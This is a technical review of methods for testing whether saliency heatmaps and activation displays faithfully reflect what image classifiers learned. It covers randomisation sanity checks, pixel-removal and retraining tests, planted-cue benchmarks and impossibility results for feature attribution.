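Sundararajan and Taly's reply defends the attribution values better than it defends the heatmap. Integrated Gradients attributions do depend on the learned weights, but an unsigned, rescaled heatmap mostly shows the part that doesn't. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative values separately.

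Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients to measure its effect, leaving an average gradient. On an Inception network, the resulting maps looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the full method. For a text classifier, the results of both versions changed after scrambling, which fits the idea that the multiplication matters because images have strong visible structure. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication. The reduced version loses the completeness property, so it is more useful as a check on the full method than as a substitute.

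### A failure may belong to the task

An MNIST image contains only one digit. A correct heatmap would mark the digit, and so might a heatmap from a random network that responds to any bright shape. The two maps could then agree even if the heatmap method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare the maps. They suspect the same of ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone in the middle of the image.

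So they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they pasted together two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. They trained a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, and so did the plain gradient. In another task, the network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and random networks again differed clearly.

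The evidence consists of example maps from artificial tasks, but that is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. It helps less with an ordinary photograph of one dog, where the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, and the viewer cannot tell which is the case. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that if both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

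How well a heatmap method does on these tests also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four heatmap methods on three object detectors, which are networks that name each object and draw a box around it. They judged the maps by eye, on 15 detections. All four methods scored equally well on the detector EfficientDet-D0, but on the older Faster R-CNN, the two based on Guided Backpropagation did much worse than the two based on Integrated Gradients. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the plain gradient. A claim that Guided Backpropagation fails is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the network and the task.

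### More change does not mean a better map

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change when the model's weights are scrambled.

One concerns the similarity measure. When SSIM compares patches A and B from two maps, one factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

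where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A map of pure noise, drawn afresh each time, would therefore get an almost perfect score despite containing no information. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods start with an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

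The other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged until it reaches them. At any stage before then, the score is g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the random layers above. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, the score cannot depend on it whatever g is, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If two groups have the same number of units but one has activations at least ten times those of the other, a theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive response in a random unit above.

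Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should hardly have changed either.

They accept the principle behind the test but would use it only to check whether scrambling changes a map at all. They noticed the problem when they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the output fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the scrambling test, did better than several gradient methods on this one. The next section covers tests of this kind.

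Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise counts for less. The gradient methods then looked much less sensitive to the weights, while Guided Backpropagation hardly moved. The second version drops the comparison between maps. It measures the disorder (entropy) of the attribution values before and after the whole network becomes random, and reports the relative increase:

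(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

This measure is based on the idea that a random network should produce a less informative map. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the original order.

The repairs help only modestly. Hedström and colleagues rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its scores and rankings stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. Across settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the repaired versions between 0.53 and 0.74. In some settings, a map of random numbers still ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though only by a small margin.

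The heatmaps from all ten methods they tested changed to some degree, and they conclude that all ten methods pass the yes/no version of the test. That includes Guided Backpropagation, for which Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change. Whether a method passes evidently depends on how much change one requires.

A heatmap clearly fails if it looks the same for the random network even though that network gives different scores. Such a heatmap cannot support a claim about what the classifier learned, at least for that network and that kind of image. Passing is less informative because noise passes too. Sarpong and Commey treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

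### The test in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use the weight test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the shortcomings of scrambling the weights from the top layer down, but keeps the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports a pass based on example images whose maps break down as more layers are randomized. This visible breakdown is enough to show that the maps depend on what the model learned, but only for the images shown.

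*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images of apple plants. The table gives each new map's rank correlation with the original map as more of the network is randomized.

| Part of the network scrambled | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next blocks down | 0.29 | 0.32 |
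| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map, and warns readers to consider this when judging the method's good scores for locating diseased areas. The sharp fall in the third row could also mean that SmoothGrad maps do depend on training, but lower in the network, where the blocks also had learned weights. The objection of Binder and colleagues applies here, because the intact lower layers would keep even a faithful map fairly stable.

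The result can still depend on the measure used to compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, the maps that the model itself produces had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals after full scrambling, where 1 means the same pattern. But the top tenth of the pixels overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The method would therefore have failed the test on cosine similarity alone and passed it on overlap alone. The two measures can disagree because smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places.

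*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind heatmaps from a trained and a scrambled network, rather than the heatmaps themselves. Many methods trace a score back through the network along a large number of paths, and the paper measures how much the distribution of those paths differs between the two networks. This measure distinguishes the networks even in cases where their heatmaps look alike. So a method can depend on the learned weights throughout its calculation but lose most of the evidence of this in the final step, when it adds everything up into one number per pixel. The result helps researchers who work with the paths, but not people who see only the heatmap.

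A heatmap that depends more strongly on the model's weights may still mark the wrong place. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, examined 11 networks on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. Pretraining on a large collection of other images made the heatmaps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently improve their overlap with the regions that people had marked as relevant.

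### The same answer with a different map

Conversely, a heatmap can change when the classifier's answer does not. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) by altering photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The labels stayed the same, but the heatmaps looked very different. Dombrowski and colleagues later found that such changes can make a heatmap look more like a chosen picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues connect this to a lack of smoothness in the functions that produce the explanations.

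The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, with the score min(x₁ + x₂, 1), has such a corner. At (0.50, 0.49) the score is 0.99 and the gradient is (1, 1). At (0.50, 0.51) the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). Changing one pixel by 0.02 changes the score by 0.01, but the map goes from highlighting both pixels to highlighting neither. A deep network has a huge number of these corners.

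Both gradients are correct for their own image, so this kind of fragility does not mean the method miscalculates. A gradient map describes only a small region around its image, and may not hold even for a near-identical photograph, let alone for huskies in general.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing the ReLU with Softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that Softplus, together with a smoother way of shrinking the grids, also made Integrated Gradients maps better at predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. However, the map then describes a smoothed network that differs slightly from the one in use.

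In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it, so that its outputs stayed the same. Some heatmaps changed, although they should not have. For example, the linear score S = 2x₁ + x₂ is 1 for the image (0.2, 0.6). Gradient times input gives (0.4, 0.6), so the second pixel ranks higher. If we add 0.5 to both pixels and subtract 1.5 from the score to compensate, the score is still 1 and the gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input gives (1.4, 1.1), so the first pixel ranks higher.

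The order has reversed because the method treats zero as the absence of a signal, and zero now represents a different shade. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the user keeps the old baseline, and avoids it in this example if the baseline shifts with the images. Anyone who knows about the shift can easily correct the fault, but a person who receives only the finished heatmap cannot notice it.

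In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon retrained standard ImageNet classifiers so that their heatmaps changed drastically while their accuracy stayed nearly the same. Grad-CAM was among the methods affected, although it had passed the randomisation tests. Passing those tests means that a map depends on the model's weights, so someone who controls the weights can alter the map.

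Two models can give identical answers on a collection of photographs and still produce very different gradient heatmaps. Suppose the top left pixel of every photograph is black, with a value of 0. If a developer adds 100 times that pixel's value to the "husky" score, no photograph's score changes. But the gradient at that pixel rises by 100, and after rescaling, the heatmap may show one bright dot and almost nothing else. The dot correctly shows how the score would respond if the pixel became lighter, but the pixel is black in every photograph in the collection. An occlusion map made with a black cover would not change at all.

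Test accuracy would not reveal such a manipulation either. An inspector who uses heatmaps to look for a forbidden cue, such as a watermark, therefore has to consider whether the classifier's developer had a reason to hide it. If so, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the cue is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

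## Does the heatmap mark what the model used?

A heatmap can pass the randomisation tests and still mark the wrong pixels. For ordinary photographs, nobody has a correct map to compare it with, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. They remove the marked pixels and measure how the classifier's score changes, build images in which only one region can matter, or compare the heatmap with a region a person outlined.

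### Removing the marked pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that need no human judgement. In the *deletion* test, a program removes a photograph's pixels in order of their heatmap values, highest first, and records the label's probability after each removal. If the heatmap ranks the right pixels first, the probability drops quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The *insertion* test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Under the formal definition in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), every deletion curve for a photograph starts at the output for the original and ends at the output for the blank image, so only the order of the pixels can make one heatmap's area smaller than another's.

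Suppose a husky photograph has four patches: the head, the body and two patches of snow. One heatmap ranks the head first, then the body, then the snow. Removing the patches in that order might take the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, where it stays. The area under this curve is 0.25, if removing all four patches counts as one unit of length. Another heatmap ranks the snow first, then the body, then the head. The probability might then go 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, with an area of 0.78. The first heatmap correctly gets the better (lower) score.

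The usual objection is that the classifier was never trained on photographs with holes in them, so the probability may fall because of the holes rather than what they cover. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the labels was still there.

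The damage can also hide differences between heatmaps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test on a *Vision Transformer* that classifies breast MRI scans. This type of network divides an image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others, a step called attention. The researchers removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, made the network ignore it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for patches removed in random order and for two heatmap methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

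| What replaces a removed patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| The scan's own lowest brightness | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM hardly beats a random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse. The black was far darker than anything in the test scans, and it probably disrupted the classifier's output wherever it appeared. With attention masking, both methods easily beat the random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider masking the most principled choice, which seems reasonable. However, a larger gap between methods doesn't by itself prove that a test is more accurate. The classifier was right on only 57% of scans, and this kind of masking requires a transformer.

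Deletion has a second weakness, whatever replaces the deleted pixels. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when either of two features is enough for the label, as in the first two-pixel classifier, the test counts whichever feature is deleted first as useless.

A high score is also less informative when the method was optimised for it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that directly optimises the insertion and deletion areas. Its maps may be good at identifying which pixels to delete first, but their scores on that test are no longer independent evidence of anything else.

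An uninformative heatmap can do well on some related scores without any optimisation. *Average Drop* multiplies the photograph by its heatmap and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and it did about as well on Average Drop as real methods. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outperformed leading methods on the measures then in use.

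### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues concluded that a classifier must be retrained on images with pixels removed before it is tested on them. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they compute a heatmap for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. For each setting, they then train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the more useful information the heatmaps had located.

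The ROAR tests used ImageNet and collections of food and bird photographs. Removing the pixels that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. An edge detector did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad did not improve the results, but two related methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Without retraining, the three basic methods all appeared to work.

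Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps describe. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But if accuracy holds, the original network may still have used those pixels. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that uses only feature x₁, although x₂ predicts the label equally well. A correct heatmap marks x₁. After x₁ is removed, the retrained model uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct heatmap fails the ROAR test. Similarly, a network that recognised huskies by the dog could, when retrained without those pixels, learn to recognise them by the snow.

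An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR shows the same problem. Each data point has 16 numbers, of which only four carry information about the label. They ranked the 12 uninformative numbers first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They take this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 numbers also contain a shared random disturbance, and the fitted model can use the 12 to subtract it from the other four. If it does, the original model depended on the 12, and the test without retraining correctly showed this. ROAR correctly showed where the data hold information about the label, but not which numbers the original model used.

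Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a heatmap's shape also affects its ROAR score. They removed a random half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one solid rectangle. The retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed, although neither removal was based on a classifier. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered gaps are easy to fill in, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

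Song and colleagues blurred existing heatmaps and ran ROAR again. Blurring uses no information about the classifier, so it cannot add any to the map, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant that fills each removed area with a noisy blend of its surroundings.

They also prove that a map can score better on ROAR while losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the first pixel determines the label. Half of all models use the first pixel and half use the second, and an accurate map always marks the pixel its model uses. Removing the marked pixel then destroys the label information for only half the models. If a map always marks the first pixel, removing that pixel destroys the label information for all of them, so this map scores better even though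 it is identical for every model.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread widely over the image. This may partly explain why those two methods succeeded.

### Planting the answer

Another approach is to train a classifier that has to use a particular region. Adding a watermark to every image with one label is not enough, because the network might still classify those images by the object shown. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained networks on a dataset built so that the relative importance of some features would be known in advance. Zhou and colleagues object that in part of this benchmark both the object and the background predict the label. A network could then use the background alone, and a heatmap that leaves the object unmarked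 would be correct.

Their own solution is to make every other cue uninformative. They collected photographs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and randomly assigned the labels in each pair, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered every image that had one of the two labels by adding a watermark or noise, or by changing the blur, brightness or hue in part of the image. A network that ignores the alteration should get about 50% right, so one that gets over 95% right on new images must be using it.

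The correct region must also include places where a cue could have appeared but did not. If a watermark appears at the top for one label and at the bottom for the other, a network may use only the top edge to tell them apart. A faithful heatmap could then highlight the empty top of an image whose watermark is at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues therefore include every area that any of the alterations could affect.

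They trained 100 networks, of which 70 passed 95% accuracy, and computed the share of each heatmap's total attribution that fell inside the correct region, which should have been close to 100%. SHAP, the best of the five methods, placed 69% of its attribution in the correct regions. These covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have placed 40% there. The methods detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Making an alteration less visible did not consistently affect most methods, but SHAP became worse at finding watermarks as they got smaller. This is a drawback because people most need help with cues they can't easily see.

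This is the strongest of the tests because the classifier cannot be the cause of a failure. But the answer is known only for the planted cue. Results varied so much between alterations that success with a watermark is weak evidence of success with hue, and even weaker evidence of success with a cue that nobody planted. The correct region is also only an outer limit on what the classifier used, so a heatmap that marks the wrong part of it still gets a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers, before explaining the real classifier, train one that has to use a known feature and check that the heatmap marks it.

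Synthetic images allow more control. *FunnyBirds*, a 2023 dataset by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, consists of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, its overall score for an explanation averages three measures: whether the explanation captures the necessary parts, whether the importance it gives each part matches the change in output when that part is removed, and whether it picks out the right parts when the label in question changes.

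Domeniconi and colleagues built a simpler dataset of circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were equally likely for every shape, so the networks must have used the shapes to reach their accuracy of about 99%. The researchers counted the whole shape as the correct region for a heatmap to mark. If a network recognised triangles by one corner, a heatmap that faithfully marked only that corner would get a low score.

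### Comparing with regions that people marked

For real photographs, researchers usually compare the heatmap with an outline of the object, as a substitute for a correct answer. The *pointing game* counts a hit when the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside the box a person drew around the object.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used it to compare 13 heatmap methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the transformers, but the objects were large and central, and a pixel chosen at random landed in the box 61% of the time. They then measured the fraction of each heatmap's total value that fell within the object's exact outline. On the same three transformers, Grad-CAM scored 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, compared with 0.18 for a random map. No method they tested this way exceeded 0.60 on any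 network.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located diseases best, but all seven methods did worse than a human expert. The gap between Grad-CAM and the expert was largest for areas that were small or had complicated shapes. Doctors should therefore be cautious about using a heatmap to locate disease.

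As with the 2013 contest for locating objects, a low score does not show that the heatmaps misrepresent the classifier. The classifier may have used something other than the target, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that annotations record where the target is, and that no annotation exists for what a model relied on. Overlap therefore measures plausibility, unless separate evidence shows that the classifier uses the region, as Zhou and colleagues established by randomizing the labels.

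### How far the tests agree

The 2025 survey found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank heatmap methods differently, although tests that all measured faithfulness should produce roughly the same order. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that tests based on removal and tests based on location can disagree about the same explanation. Kares and colleagues found that good scores don't reliably identify the maps that help people most.

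Domeniconi and colleagues used planted answers to judge the other tests. On both their shapes and FunnyBirds, Average Drop, though widely used, agreed least with the known answer, and ROAD agreed better. But ROAD depends only on how the pixels are ranked. Raising every value of one heatmap to the power of 1/8 turned a few highlights into a broad glow, yet its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. They therefore combined ROAD with two measures that take account of a map's actual values.

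Some scores contain almost no signal. *Faithfulness correlation* changes random groups of pixels and checks whether changing groups with higher attributions alters the output more. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, the average correlation for each combination of method and network lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. The settings may explain these results. Each group had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so the output may barely have changed. They also tried only 20 groups per image. With so few, correlations typically vary by about 0.23 even when the quantities are unrelated, which is close to the variation they observed between images. They note that their finding applies to this configuration, but much of the configuration is the default in a popular software package.

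Results on one network also don't reliably predict results on another. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the pointing game, the rankings for different networks had an average correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM came first on several networks and last on one.

A method can also beat a random map for trivial reasons, such as tending to highlight the centre of the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect AI-generated pictures, argues that researchers should compare heatmaps with the best trivial alternative rather than a random map. Its own results were negative, but it reports that several methods beat a random baseline on photographs of objects.

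Because the tests measure different things, a heatmap can do well on one and badly on another without any of them being in error.

### A limit on what some heatmaps can tell

The tests so far examine heatmap methods case by case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that certain conclusions are unsafe for a whole class of methods, no matter how carefully someone computes the map.

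The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score (or the average score over several baselines). Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each pixel's attribution is the one the method would give for that pixel's function alone.

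The user wants to know how the score would respond if one pixel changed by up to δ, for example whether it would rise, fall or stay the same. The theorem needs two conditions. First, the baseline must give the pixel at least some values outside this range, as a black image does for most pixels. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any given way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks can do this easily.

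Now take any rule that looks at the attribution and answers yes or no, for instance "the score depends on this pixel". Its *sensitivity* is the probability of a yes when yes is correct, and its *specificity* is the probability of a no when no is correct, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than a coin toss, which already reaches this limit with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5.

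An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline, and the user wants to know how the score changes as the brightness goes from 0.7 to 0.9. Because there is only one pixel, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. The table shows four possible classifiers, whose scores change linearly between the points given.

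| | Score at 0 | at 0.7 | at 0.8 | at 0.9 | Attribution | Gradient at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

A, B and C all have an attribution of 1, although brightening the pixel raises the score of A, lowers that of B and has no effect on C. D behaves exactly like A between 0.7 and 0.9, but its attribution is 0. The attribution depends on the score at a distant shade of the pixel, which the user did not ask about. Linearity extends the argument to full images, because a network's score may depend on only one of an image's many pixels.

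A feature can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would not raise the score, and a feature with zero attribution can still be relevant.

These attributions still add up to the difference from the baseline, so someone who wants to divide up that difference can use them, and the theorem does not show that they are wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably answers the question about sensitivity if the change is small enough. In a linear model, every method they consider recovers the behaviour correctly. The guarantee fails for the least favourable model, which need not resemble the networks people train.

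Two further results suggest that the problem also affects models that were not contrived to show it. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, using the sign of a complete and linear attribution to tell whether the score was rising gave the wrong answer at least a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on digits, clothing and small colour photographs, and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than chance at predicting the effect. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, also did little better than chance, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation. A single pixel has very little influence on a photograph's label, and people who read heatmaps usually care about regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments did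 not test them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can avoid this problem.

### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the classifier on altered images to find out. To check whether a score depends on a pixel, the user can set the pixel to random values within the range of interest and see whether the score ever changes by more than a chosen threshold ε. This never raises a false alarm. If the score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the pixel, n trials detect a real dependence with a probability of at least

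1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a pixel range of δ = 0.05 and a threshold of ε = 0.01, five trials give a probability of 92%.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together. For a ten-pixel watermark and the same thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to reach a probability of over 90%. They chose this procedure because it works for every model within the limit L, and they expect that models with more structure allow procedures with fewer runs.

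A narrower question, such as whether a particular watermark affects the score of a particular X-ray, can take much less work to answer. It requires running the classifier only twice, once with the watermark and once without it. Zhou and colleagues recommend this comparison for any cue that developers already suspect, but add that developers can't realistically anticipate every cue in a dataset. A heatmap may help them find a region worth testing, but if they rely on it to choose what to test, any cue it fails to highlight will go untested.

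## How activation displays are made and how they can mislead

Claims such as "this channel detects dog faces" are based on activation displays, which researchers make in four main ways. They synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit, collect the photographs that activate it most, map where it is active in a photograph, or match it automatically with labelled concepts.

### Synthesising an image

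Feature visualisation, or *activation maximisation*, searches for an image to which a unit responds as strongly as possible:

1. Choose a unit, or the class score of a label, and write a(x) for its response to an image x.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel, and change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response: x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
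4. Repeat with the new image.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 such steps. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which describes what became the standard version, uses 2,560. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Left to itself, the search ends in noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not fully understand why, though they trace part of the problem to the layers that shrink the grids, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers therefore restrain the search, often by subtracting a penalty:

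maximise a(x) − λR(x)

Here R(x) grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets its weight. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as R. *SALVE* (2025) adds *total variation*, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels.

A penalty can change what the picture seems to show. Suppose two units each take two neighbouring pixels as input, with brightness measured from mid-grey. One responds to a bright patch, a = x₁ + x₂, and the other to an edge, a = x₁ − x₂. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared values, the images that maximise activation minus penalty are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding (x₁ − x₂)² to the penalty, to discourage differences between neighbours, leaves the first image at (1, 1) but fades the second to (0.2, −0.2). Both units are as sensitive as before, yet a viewer would see a clear patch for one and almost plain grey for the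 other. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that penalties on fine detail discourage real edges along with the noise.

Other restraints also affect the image. Many programs shift, rotate and rescale it at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a method called MACO, which treats the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave, and lets the search change only how the waves line up. This sets the balance of coarse and fine detail in advance, regardless of what would activate the unit most. The strongest restraint limits the search to pictures that a generator trained on real images can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came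 from the generator.

Whoever makes the display also has to decide when to stop the optimisation. No principled rule exists for this, so for one figure in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the images that looked best, some after 512 steps and others after only 6. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue images, warns that such pictures depend on the optimisation settings as well as on the network, and advises against reading them as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

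### Photographs, maps and automatic labels

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are free of these artefacts, but they also show whatever else was in the scene. If a unit responds to grass and most of the grassy photographs include cows, the nine that activate it most may all show cows. A synthetic image can help because the search that produces it does not favour adding a cow unless the cow raises the unit's response.

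Each kind of display can correct the other. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated an image for one GoogLeNet channel, and it showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, optimising them to differ from each other. Some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so fur texture was a better guess. The photographs that activated the channel most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

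A map of where a unit fires is its grid of activations, enlarged and laid over the photograph. It narrows down which part of the scene the unit responds to but, unlike a heatmap, contains no information about any class score. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found this narrowing necessary for early layers, where features often respond to only a few patches of an image and sometimes to one. Whole photographs were uninformative, so the paper shows the top patches instead.

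In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the naming of units. To do this they needed a large set of images with concepts already marked, so they assembled one called Broden. It has 1,197 classes, most marked pixel by pixel, according to the extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). A single pixel on a black cat's leg can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

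For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. It marks those positions, enlarges the resulting mask to the size of the image, and compares it with the pixels marked for each concept:

IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either)

The counts cover the whole collection, and the unit is labeled with the concept that has the highest intersection over union (IoU). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives the usual IoU threshold as 0.04.

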